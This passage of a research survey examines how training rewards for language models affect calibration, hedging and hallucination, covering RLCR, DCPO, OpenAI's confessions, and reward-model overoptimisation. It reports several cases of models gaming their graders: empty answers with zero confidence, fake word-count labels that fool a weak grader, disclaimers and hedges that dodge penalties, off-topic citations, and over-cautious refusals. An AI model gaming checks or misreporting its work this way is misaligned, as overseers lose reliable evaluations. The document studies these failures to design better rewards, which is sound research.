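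They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and then its confidence. They used GRPO without the KL penalty or the usual division of advantages by their standard deviation.

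In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means stated confidence doesn't help tell them apart. The last column averages six tests on other subjects.

| Training | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, other tests |
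|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, confidence from a second trained model | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Half a point for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Brier reward alone | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |
| Correctness plus Brier (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

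The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward gave almost every answer near-100% confidence. Its calibration error was 0.37, the same as if it had always given 100% confidence and been right 63% of the time. RLCR removed nearly all of this error and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Training with the Brier reward alone produced a perfect Brier score and no calibration error, but accuracy fell to 0%. Damani and colleagues started that run from the model that was already right 63% of the time, and it soon wrote empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. This is a clear case of reward hacking, since the model met the calibration target by giving answers that were certain to be wrong.

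A model can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence is no help in deciding which answers to show. If it stated 62% on every question, it would have a calibration error near 0 and a Brier score of about 0.24, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 is better evidence that its confidence varies with the question, but it also means that a wrong answer gets a higher confidence than a right one in nearly a third of comparisons. Any confidence threshold will therefore hide some right answers and show some wrong ones.

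The row for abstaining is the closest to a direct comparison with a penalty. A right answer earned 1, abstaining 0.5 and an error 0, which is equivalent to the three-valued reward from the previous section. Damani and colleagues then told the model never to abstain and asked for its confidence, which was much less accurate than RLCR's. They explain that this reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. However, the comparison gives RLCR an advantage, because only RLCR trained the model to state a number. A fairer test would withhold RLCR's answers when its stated confidence is below 0.5, then count each model's right, wrong and withheld answers.

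Asking a model to analyse its uncertainty helped little without the reward. Giving the right-or-wrong model the same instructions reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the written analysis, and it wrote less than half as much text.

Calibration only partly carried over to new subjects. On the six other tests, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, about half the untrained model's but seven times its own error on HotpotQA. When the researchers sampled several conflicting answers to one of these questions, the stated confidences often added up to more than 100%. Overconfidence can also look like good calibration. On CommonsenseQA, every method got about 90% right, so the right-or-wrong model's usual confidence of 85% to 100% happened to match its accuracy.

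### Does honest confidence cost accuracy?

RLCR's accuracy is comparable to that of ordinary training, as Damani and colleagues say, but the small differences all favour ordinary training. RLCR scored 0.9 points lower on HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-7B, 0.2 lower on mathematics, 0.4 lower with OLMo-2-7B and 0.9 lower with Qwen3-8B.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) confirmed the problem that RLCR addresses. During GRPO training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence grew. They then tested RLCR on AIME24, a set of hard competition problems, where it improved calibration but gave noticeably fewer right answers than GRPO.

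Ma and colleagues prove that if a model is overconfident overall but its more confident responses are right more often, the update that improves calibration points partly against the one that improves accuracy. Training can lower the model's average confidence by making its confident responses less probable, but those are the responses most likely to be right. This is compatible with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best possible behaviour, not the path training takes towards it. Che and colleagues' formula suggests a further reason for the conflict. At a weight of 1, a right answer earns the least reward when the stated confidence is low, as it should be on hard problems.

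Ma and colleagues' remedy, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration, so stating low confidence can't reduce the reward for reasoning that led to a right answer. DCPO compares the confidence with both the outcome of the single response and the share of right answers in the group of samples. The group's average is a steadier target, because a single outcome is always 0 or 1, however uncertain the question.

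Across five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and beat RLCR's by 4.3%. Its calibration error was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the untrained Qwen3-8B.

Damani and colleagues had tried a similar separation with less success. They took a model already trained on right-or-wrong rewards and then trained only its analysis and confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0%, but AUROC was 0.53, hardly better than chance. They suspect that this model was a poor starting point because its earlier training may have made its outputs too uniform. DCPO trains both parts during the same run, which may be why it worked better. The evidence so far favours separate rewards where accuracy on hard problems matters, though it comes mainly from the team that proposed them.

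### A confidence read from inside the model

Unlike these two studies, the one by Che and colleagues measured how many answers clear a confidence threshold. It used the same mixture of easy and hard questions that had led their penalised models to refuse almost everything. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer every question, using the Brier reward plus 2 points for a right answer. In three runs, coverage of questions it usually got right rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7B model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

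The smaller model still withheld answers to about a fifth of the questions it could answer, far fewer than under the penalty. The difference between the two methods depends on the threshold. In Che and colleagues' simulations, at a penalty of 4.5, the confidence method achieved at least 97% of the possible benefit, while the penalty method produced no answers. At a penalty of 1, the same simulated questions were easy enough on average that neither method collapsed.

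In these runs, the confidence came from a linear probe, not from the model's words. The probe computed a weighted sum of the model's internal activations after the model had processed the question. The results therefore show that training can build a usable confidence signal inside the model, but not that the model would state that confidence in its output.

The proof covers a number that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so that training can always nudge it towards the true chance. But a confidence written as text is sampled like any other word, and a model that never writes "0.9" can't earn a reward for it. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the trained model used the whole range from 0 to 1, so this problem didn't arise.

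Two problems with the reward could undo the benefit. First, a developer might stop scoring differences in confidence below the threshold, because users will never see those answers. In Che and colleagues' simulations, this recreated a region where training had no effect, and the learned confidence drifted onto the threshold. Second, grading errors can distort the learned confidence. If the grader accepts one wrong answer in ten, an answer with a 50% chance of being right passes 55% of the time, so the model scores best by stating 55% confidence. Che and colleagues therefore limit their claims to answers that a program can check.

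### What does a stated confidence measure?

A threshold on stated confidence is useful only if that confidence tracks correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) finds that in existing models it more closely tracks whether the model will commit to its answer. In the experiment, a model first answered a question and, in a separate step, stated its confidence, without any mention of abstaining. Later it saw its answer again and either committed to showing it to a fictitious user or replaced it with "I don't know".

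Kumaran then calculated how well the stated confidence predicted whether the model would abstain and whether its answer was right. Across eight models, four sets of questions and several ways of asking, AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for predicting abstention than for predicting correctness. On one test, Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 out of 100 for more than 98% of its answers, so no threshold could have separated those answers from one another.

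Part of this gap could be harmless. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is low, its confidence will predict abstention almost perfectly, even if that confidence is a genuine but imprecise estimate of whether the answer is correct. To test this, Kumaran used a second measure, the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option on multiple-choice questions. In models that answer without a reasoning stage, this token probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 against roughly 0.5 to 0.7, and it showed no comparable gap. Kumaran then removed from the stated confidence everything it shared with the token probability. What remained still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49), which would not happen if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness.

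The model's internal state showed the same pattern. In Gemma 4, a linear probe applied just after the answer, before the model was asked about abstaining, predicted whether it would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Changing the activations along a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

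This weakens the case for putting a threshold on the confidence of a model that has had no calibration training, because the threshold would largely reproduce the model's existing tendency to commit. It is less of an objection to RLCR or DCPO. Kumaran tested models as released, and one suggested explanation is that their training rewarded cautious or confident behaviour without tying it to correctness. A Brier reward ties stated confidence to correctness, and in Damani and colleagues' experiment it raised the AUROC for correctness from 0.54 to 0.69. Repeating the two-phase test on a model trained this way would show whether the gap closes.

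Token probabilities can't always replace stated confidence. Models that reason at length usually settle on an answer before they state it, so the probability of the final answer is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In these models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

Kumaran's results are also relevant to Che and colleagues' probe, which reads the model's state before it answers. In Gemma 4, a probe at that point barely predicted correctness (0.53). But Che and colleagues trained the whole model along with the probe, and their questions fell into two sharply different groups, those the model mostly got right and those it mostly got wrong. Separating these groups is much easier than ranking questions of similar difficulty.

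### Confessions with a separate reward

A stated confidence is a single number, but a model could also report in words how it produced an answer and where it fell short. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do this. After its main answer, the model receives a further instruction to write a "confession". It lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, a quarter of the training episodes used this procedure.

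The confession's score never affects the reward for the main answer. If admitting a fault lowered that reward, training would favour concealment. If the two scores were added together and applied to the whole response, the model might learn to write answers that are easy to confess to, just as the Brier reward alone produced empty answers with confidence 0. With separate rewards, a model that deceived the grader keeps the reward for its answer and can earn more by admitting the deception. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

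The reward model that scores confessions can also make mistakes, so a model could try to deceive it. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually earn more reward. If a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time while a trick passes 50% of the time, training favours the trick. If denying the trick also works 50% of the time, admitting it earns more reward as long as the reward model accepts the admission more than half the time. The reward model usually should, because the model can point to the trick, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching a whole answer for hidden ones.

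OpenAI tested this by deliberately training a model against a weak grader. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader counted badly, and the model learned to print "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. Its answers fooled the grader increasingly often. The same weak grader scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure. In the letter example, it acknowledged in its confession that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

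Across evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in half of all cases, it would have failed to admit about 9% of its misbehaviour.

Confessions are better suited to exposing grader gaming than to exposing ordinary hallucinations. OpenAI found that almost all the failures that confessions missed occurred when the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't detected its mistake. If a model treats a false date as true, an honest confession would repeat the error. A confession could reveal a padded answer or a guess presented as fact, if the model identifies it as a fault.

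OpenAI presents the method as a proof of concept that reveals bad behaviour without preventing it. Developers could try to prevent it by deducting points from the main answer for any faults the confession admits, but this would again give the model a reason to hide them. Barak and colleagues add that the fixed format limits what a confession can reveal, since a model may answer honestly about the faults it is asked about and omit others.

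## When does hedged wording escape the penalty?

Most answers express doubt in words such as "may", "possibly" or "some sources suggest", not as a number. These hedges can show the reader which claims to check, but they can also let a false claim escape the penalty if the grader demands less evidence for hedged claims than for unhedged ones.

### One birth date in three wordings

Suppose the reference documents give a composer's date of birth as 3 March 1852, but the model's best guess is 1847. It could write any of these sentences:

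- "She was born in 1847."
- "She may have been born around 1847."
- "Sources differ on when she was born."

A strict grader rejects all three. The first contradicts the documents, the second is vague about something they make clear, and the third claims they disagree when they don't. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which describes a method for training models to caption images, uses a judge of this type. The judge is instructed to count "possibly A" or "A or B" as an error when the image clearly shows which is right, but to allow such wording when the image is ambiguous.

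That rule suits captions, because the model and the judge have the same image. It is harsher on a model that answers from memory while only the grader has the documents. The model may be honestly unsure of a date that the documents state, and a strict grader then penalizes "may have been" as it would a confident mistake.

Hedged wording can escape the penalty when a lenient grader treats the hedge as part of the claim. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) uses a scoring rubric of this kind. Words such as "likely" and "often" determine what the evidence has to show, and a claim gets the best score if its wording already allows for any contrary evidence. This is a fair reading of English, since one exception doesn't refute "often", but as a training reward it would make it easy for hedged claims to pass. A grader could accept "may have been born around 1847" when the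 correct year is 1852 because the two are only five years apart, and it could let "sources differ" pass as a mere disclaimer.

Many graders never receive the original sentence, because a claim extractor first splits the answer into claims. If the extractor shortens the second sentence to "She was born around 1847", the hedge gives little protection. *CREDENCE* (2026), a study of claim splitting for automated fact-checking, finds that splitting in the style of FActScore often weakens such qualifications. In one example, a report of what people "said they thought" became a stronger claim about what they believed. CREDENCE's method preserves this framing, and its fact-checking accuracy was higher on all five test sets, by 1 to 22 percentage points. That gain may not all come from preserving hedges, because FActScore-style splitting also tends to cut claims too finely.

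A hedge also escapes the penalty completely if the extractor finds nothing in it to check. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) presents Claimify, an extractor that labels a sentence "No verifiable claims" if its final stage returns none. This happened in only 0.8% of cases in the paper's experiments, but training against such an extractor could push a model to write more of these sentences. A likely example is "Sources differ on when she was born", which gives no date to look up.

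### A grading prompt that exempts disclaimers

Wang and colleagues, whose all-or-nothing reward shortened long answers, publish their grader's full instructions. The grader labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or "no_rad", which covers sentences that need no factual support, such as opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers. An answer passes the factual check if every sentence is supported or "no_rad". An answer containing only disclaimers, such as "I can't confirm the details of her life. Please consult a reliable biography.", therefore passes.

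The grader must mark a factual sentence as unsupported unless it can quote a clear supporting excerpt from the documents, and it may not use its own knowledge. But the instructions have no rule for hedged claims, so the result for "She may have been born around 1847" depends on whether the grader treats it as a claim or a disclaimer.

Under an all-or-nothing reward, that one label can decide the whole score. Suppose a biography has 19 sentences that are certain to pass and one date with a 70% chance of being right. The biography passes 70% of the time if the model states the date flatly, but always passes if the model words the date so that the grader labels the sentence a disclaimer.

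The small deductions for thin content and faulty formatting discourage empty answers, but an answer made of disclaimers still keeps 0.8 points, the same as a refusal, or 0.6 if it repeats itself. The grader also records whether the answer fully addresses the user's request, but the reward formula doesn't use this verdict. It would be easy to add, and would correct the problem because a string of disclaimers doesn't fully address the request.

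*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) argues more generally that a reward must give credit for including what an answer should contain, not only for leaving out what it should avoid. The answer "Sources differ" would earn nothing under a criterion such as "gives the year of birth".

### What a hedge earns

The incentive is easiest to calculate under the counting rule, in which a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses λ. Let q be the chance that a claim is right. Suppose that a true claim earns only w points if the model hedges it, and that the grader excuses a share ν (the Greek letter nu) of false hedged claims, giving them 0 instead of −λ. The expected scores are

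flat claim: q − λ(1 − q)

hedged claim: wq − λ(1 − ν)(1 − q)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from hedging:

λν(1 − q) − (1 − w)q

The first term is the penalty that the hedge avoids, and the second is the credit it loses. If true hedged claims earn full credit, w is 1 and the second term is zero. Hedging then never scores worse than a flat statement, however sure the model is, and it scores better whenever the claim might be false and the grader doesn't penalize some false hedged claims.

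If hedged truths earn less than full credit, hedging pays only when

q < λν / (λν + 1 − w)

If the penalty is 1, all false hedged claims are excused and true ones earn half credit (λ = 1, ν = 1, w = 0.5), the limit is 1 ÷ 1.5, or two thirds. The table gives expected scores for this case and for full credit.

| Chance of being right | Flat claim | Hedged, full credit | Hedged, half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
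| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 67% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A harsher penalty makes hedging score better than a plain answer over a wider range of confidence. If a hedged answer earns half credit when right and loses nothing when wrong, hedging scores better below 67% confidence at a penalty of 1, below 89% at a penalty of 4 and below 95% at a penalty of 9. Without a penalty, the model would have no reason to hedge.

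The model can also leave the claim out and score 0. When the grader excuses every false hedge, a hedged claim can't score below 0, so even a wild guess is worth including with a "may" in front of it. A grader that excuses only some false hedges changes this. Hedging then beats omission only when

q > λ(1 − ν) / (w + λ(1 − ν))

Hedging can be the best of the three options only if this lower limit is below the upper one, which requires w + ν to be greater than 1, whatever the penalty. If both are 0.5 and the penalty is 1, a hedge halves the expected score of a flat claim, so stating or omitting the claim always scores at least as well. With w at 0.8, ν at 0.6 and the same penalty, the model scores best by omitting claims below 33% confidence, hedging those between 33% and 75%, and stating the rest flatly, so the grader would reward hedges that mark doubtful claims.

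Hedges help a reader only if they vary with the model's uncertainty. If a biography has 20 claims, four of them false, and the model hedges five claims, including the four false ones, a reader can find every error by checking those five, whereas hedging all 20 would leave the reader with all 20 to check. Under the full-credit rule, with a penalty of 1 for each unhedged false claim and none for hedged ones, both versions score 16, against 12 for a biography without hedges. With half credit for hedged true claims, the selective version scores 15.5 and the blanket version 8.

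Training under the full-credit rule also can't correct a model that hedges everything, because hedged and unhedged answers earn the same reward on claims the model always gets right. A model that learns to hedge doubtful claims can therefore start hedging certain ones too without losing reward. Scoring numerical confidence with the Brier score avoids this, because understating confidence in a true claim lowers the reward.

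### Do models hedge more when training penalises errors?

*ClaimDiff-RL* provides the most direct measurement. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, a model that accepts images, on long captions written by Gemini-3-Pro-Preview. They then trained it with GRPO on 10,000 images, sampling eight captions for each. Gemini also judged each new caption by comparing it with a reference caption, checking every difference against the image and recording the errors in both captions.

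The judge's instructions already counted needless hedges as errors, but the researchers added a separate ambiguity penalty. A program counts phrases such as "possibly", "might be" and "hard to tell". It allows one hedge for every 90 words and cuts the reward by about 10% for each extra one, so five extra hedges reduce it by 39%.

The model's captions contained 0.89 hedging phrases per 100 words with this penalty and 1.75 without it. In a 250-word caption, that is about two hedges compared with four or more. The penalty exempts two hedges at that length, so the model ended up hedging about as often as it could without losing reward. Removing the extra hedges made little difference to accuracy on 160 test images. Hallucinations went from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and missing facts from 0.76 to 0.80.

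This shows that the ambiguity penalty reduces hedging, but not that penalising false claims caused the hedging, because the paper gives no hedging rate for the model before reinforcement learning. The phrase list also includes "around" and "appears", which are common in plain descriptions of a scene, so some of the counted phrases may not be hedges. Counting phrases is also a crude remedy because it allows as many hedges for a sharp photograph as for a blurred one, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may hedge in ways their program doesn't detect.

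A looser parallel, with no hallucination penalty, comes from *CoRe* (2026), which describes a model that rewrites users' queries for a video search engine. During a pilot, the model learned to hedge by appending clauses that mentioned several things the user might have meant. The relevance model that supplied the reward gave slightly higher scores to queries that shared words with the videos, so covering several meanings scored better than committing to one. The developers responded by penalising length.

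Wang and colleagues report shorter answers and more refusals, but not how often their models hedged. The claim that hallucination penalties increase hedging therefore has more support from argument than from measurement. The arithmetic shows when hedging would raise a model's reward, and *ClaimDiff-RL* shows that hedging changes with the reward, but neither shows how much hedging an ordinary factuality reward produces.

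### Matching the wording to the confidence

Wang and colleagues suggest training a model to sound firm when it is confident, to sound tentative when it is moderately confident, and to refuse when its confidence is low. Other researchers had already begun to study the match between wording and confidence. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) examines whether an answer's decisiveness matches the model's own uncertainty, rather than whether the answer is true. It scores decisiveness numerically to distinguish stronger hedges from weaker ones. In the same year, Neil Band and colleagues studied the subject in longer texts in *Linguistic calibration of long-form generations*.

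*MetaFaith* (2025) tested a wide range of models and found that how decisively they worded their answers generally did not match how uncertain they were. Its prompts, which require no training, improved the match by up to 61%.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) later used reinforcement learning to train models to attach a confidence score to every sentence. They estimated how sure a model was by sampling several answers and measuring their consistency. They mainly rewarded scores that matched this estimate, with further reward terms for correctness, calibration against accuracy, and format.

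The model also predicted how well its own scores would match. When an answer's scores matched better than the group's average, an accurate prediction increased that answer's training weight, up to double. In a separate step, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite rewrote the answers with hedges that fit the scores.

They trained each model on 2,000 questions from one collection and tested it on ten collections. In the table, faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the expressed confidence fully matches the estimate.

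| Method (faithfulness / accuracy) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 / 31% | 0.54 / 55% |
| MetaFaith prompts | 0.67 / 28% | 0.63 / 51% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, scores | 0.77 / 40% | 0.51 / 59% |
| With self-prediction, scores | 0.84 / 41% | 0.83 / 57% |
| With self-prediction, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 / 41% | 0.83 / 57% |

Both trained models were more faithful than GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini-3.1-Pro (0.70), even though the latter two used the MetaFaith prompts. The prompts lowered the two small models' accuracy by three or four points, whereas *MetaFaith* reported no loss of performance. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on Qwen, so Qwen's result depended on the self-prediction step.

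The hedges played no part in the training reward, so a model could not increase its reward by softening its language. Liu and colleagues had other reasons for separating the steps. They wanted to adapt the wording to different readers without retraining. They also note that reinforcement learning tends to reduce variety, and that the usual measures of faithfulness don't penalise repeating the same hedge.

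*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also adjusts the wording after the answer is finished. It represents the confidence that a phrase conveys as a spread of probabilities instead of a single number. The adjusted wording can't be better than the confidence estimate it's based on, and the most reliable estimate tested requires sampling several answers, which takes much more compute.

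Faithful wording is not necessarily accurate. If a model gives 1847 in every sample, its estimated confidence is 100%, and the faithful sentence is an unhedged "She was born in 1847", even if the year is wrong. The method can prevent blanket hedging on facts the model is sure of, but correcting consistent errors still requires feedback on whether the answers are true.

### What readers do with a hedge

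The human evaluations in these studies measure preference. In 83% of comparisons, annotators preferred *MetaFaith*'s answers to those produced by simply asking the model to express uncertainty. Liu and colleagues compared their rewritten answers with those of an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on fixed sentence templates. Annotators chose the rewritten answers 98% of the time for variety, 98% for naturalness, 96% for suitability to the context and 95% for helpfulness. The earlier method tended to repeat the same hedges, especially in long answers.

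Both evaluations compare one way of expressing uncertainty with another. They are good evidence that people dislike formulaic hedging, but not that hedges lead people to better decisions. Someone who reads "She may have been born around 1847" might look up the date, copy it without the "may", or distrust the whole biography.

The penalty for a false hedged claim should depend on how readers react to the hedge. If they usually ignore the "may", the claim does as much harm as a flat one and should get the full penalty. If they usually check the claim, the hedge prevents some of the harm, which justifies a smaller penalty.

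## How often do models game the graders that train them, and does the habit spread?

Models that shortened biographies or refused easy questions earned reward because the grader's score differed from what its designers wanted. Every training score is a measurable proxy for the real goal, so the problem is not limited to hallucination penalties. Research on reward hacking also covers preference ratings, citations and computer tasks, though some of it applies more directly to factuality training than the rest.

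### When the score rises and quality falls

Many chatbots learn from a reward model, a language model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Too much training against the reward model can make answers worse while their scores improve, which researchers call overoptimisation. Measuring this directly would require people to judge a very large number of answers, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges.

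This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used 100,000 of these comparisons to train and check smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against a proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

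Two formulas describe the gold score, with the starting model's score set to 0:

best-of-n sampling: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so it measures how far optimisation has moved the model's answers. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly overoptimisation reduces it.

By the formulas, the gain falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak in best-of-n sampling, and at about 7.4 times in reinforcement learning. Suppose quality is highest when the proxy picks the best of 19 answers. The formula predicts that the best of about 8,100 would then be no better for the user than a randomly chosen answer, although its proxy score would be much higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the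 results up to n = 60,000.

Random grading errors alone would not produce this fall. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then on average 1 point better in true quality, and one that scores 4 points above average is 2 points better. Quality rises half as fast as the score, but it still rises. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that the decline must come from a different kind of noise or from another cause. Similarly, a factuality grader that misjudges claims at random weakens the training signal, but one that consistently passes disclaimers gives the model something to exploit.

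The KL anchor did not improve the trade-off. At any given distance from the starting model, answers had the same gold score with or without the anchor, so its effect resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a stronger anchor prevented brief, uninformative answers. The two results are compatible because an anchor can keep a model from reaching the harmful part of the curve without improving the curve itself.

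More capable models did not overoptimise sooner. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from the training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Training the proxy on more comparisons raised the gold score, although fewer than about 2,000 barely helped. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) lists this as a gap in their work. Developers therefore can't use the curve to calculate how many labelled examples a grader needs.

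Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO-style methods, which learn directly from pairs of answers, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence that quality rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for the curve's exact shape. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues trained a model for factuality on pairs of similar length, it became more precise but lost most quality comparisons.

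Both experiments studied general preferences and used another model to measure true quality. A grader that checks claims against documents makes different mistakes, so there is no reason to expect its curve to have the same constants. In either case, developers who watch only the training reward can't see when true quality peaks, because the reward keeps rising afterward.

### A reward for references that exist

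An invented reference is a hallucination that a program can check without judging its meaning. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford course project, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO to cite real papers when answering medical questions. A program looked up each reference in CrossRef and OpenAlex, two databases of scholarly works. The reward was

(real references − 2 × invented references) ÷ all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

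An answer with no references scored −1.

The model was trained on questions about COVID-19 and tested on 40 other medical questions, each answered four times. The share of its references that were invented fell from 85.5% before training to 76.7% at the best checkpoint, after 750 training steps. The number of real references across the 160 answers rose from 168 to 287, while the average number of references per answer hardly changed (7.2 before, 7.7 after). The share of answers with only invented references fell from 39% to 28%.

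The reward checked whether a paper existed but not whether it was relevant. On a question about cancer, the model learned to cite the landmark trials of immunotherapy, which was an improvement. On a niche question, it began citing famous papers on other topics. Both changes fit a strategy of favoring much-cited papers, which are easier to recall correctly. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89. The share of references with a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, fell from 54% to 14%. Leaving out a DOI harms readers only if it was real, because a real DOI is the quickest way to find a paper.

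Goyal calls the gain "genuine, not gamed". The count of real references supports "genuine", but "not gamed" is less certain. Off-topic citations earn full reward for something the user doesn't want, which is reward hacking in the sense used here, even if every reference is real. Goyal also argues that the model no longer earned reward by citing sparsely, because answers with a positive reward contained 2.5 references on average before training and 7.5 afterward. But only 1.9% and 2.5% of the 160 answers, respectively, had a positive reward, so the comparison is between about three answers and four.

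The reward also left open a loophole that Goyal meant to close by giving a score of −1 to answers that cited nothing. If a share p of an answer's references is real, the first term of the reward is 3p − 2, which is below −1 whenever p is less than a third. The model's share of real references was 14.5% before training and 23.3% at its best, and its average reward rose from −1.56 to −1.31, so it would have scored higher by leaving out every reference. It probably didn't learn to do this because it rarely or never wrote an answer without references, and GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples, here four answers per question. A model that sometimes omitted its references might have learned to always omit them.

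Goyal also counted hedges such as "may" and "suggests" before and after training, a comparison that *ClaimDiff-RL* lacked. The 8B model used 4.18 per thousand characters before training and 4.05 at the best checkpoint. A 3B model's rate rose from 4.26 to 4.73. The penalty for inventing references therefore had little effect on hedging, but hedging could not have helped the model avoid the penalty, because the program checked only the references.

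After step 750, the results got slightly worse, and the model invented between 78% and 80% of its references at the later checkpoints. This resembles Gao and colleagues' curve, except that their proxy score kept rising as quality fell, whereas here the reward on the test questions fell too. Goyal suspects that the model had drifted too far from its starting behaviour.

The main 8B result comes from one random seed and one small test set. Goyal also used the test questions to pick the best checkpoint, which inflates the reported figure, although even the later checkpoints beat the untrained model. The project is reasonable evidence that a simple database check can reduce invented references by several percentage points. It also shows that such a reward allows the model to drift to off-topic papers, but a few examples aren't enough to tell how often this happens.

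### Caution and style as shortcuts

A model can become too cautious even if nobody penalises its hallucinations. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists overly cautious answers among the typical results of optimising too hard against a learned reward model, along with excessive redundancy and imitation of a good style without substance.

They trace such behaviour to what they call reward misgeneralisation. A reward model is trained on which answers people preferred, not on their reasons, so it can learn to reward a feature that tends to accompany good answers but doesn't make them good. Length is the best-known example. Similarly, if the preferred answers in the training data often carry warnings, the reward model may learn to score warnings highly, even on questions that need none.

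Over-refusal can be hard to trace to one cause because developers often combine a factuality reward with a learned reward model for general quality. If the trained model declines questions it could answer, the cause may be the hallucination penalty, a reward model that rewards caution, or both. Training the same model without the penalty would help to separate their effects.

Miao and colleagues propose a way to detect reward hacking during training. Their reward model compresses each answer into an internal representation designed to keep only information relevant to human preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked answers consistently lay far, in this representation, from the answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. The researchers count an answer as an outlier if it would be very improbable under the distribution of those earlier answers, and use the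 share of outliers as a warning signal. They also penalise the distance during training.

The method may be less sensitive to cases where a model withholds information. Many models already write "I don't know" before training, and a short biography looks much like any other short biography. The problem with both is that the model could have given more, which may not make the text unusual. The researchers' results concern preference training, so it is an open question whether omissions produced by a hallucination penalty also stand out.

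The ambiguous replies in *KARL* and the stylised replies in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* showed that general-purpose language models have similar weaknesses when they act as judges. These cases are directly relevant to hallucination penalties because the judges' verdicts were the training reward.

Judges fail to catch empty and stylised answers for different reasons. An empty answer contains no false claims, so a judge that checks only for those has nothing to penalise, and making it stricter doesn't help. A judge that rates overall quality can give a higher score for confident wording or neat structure, which are easier to produce than correct facts.

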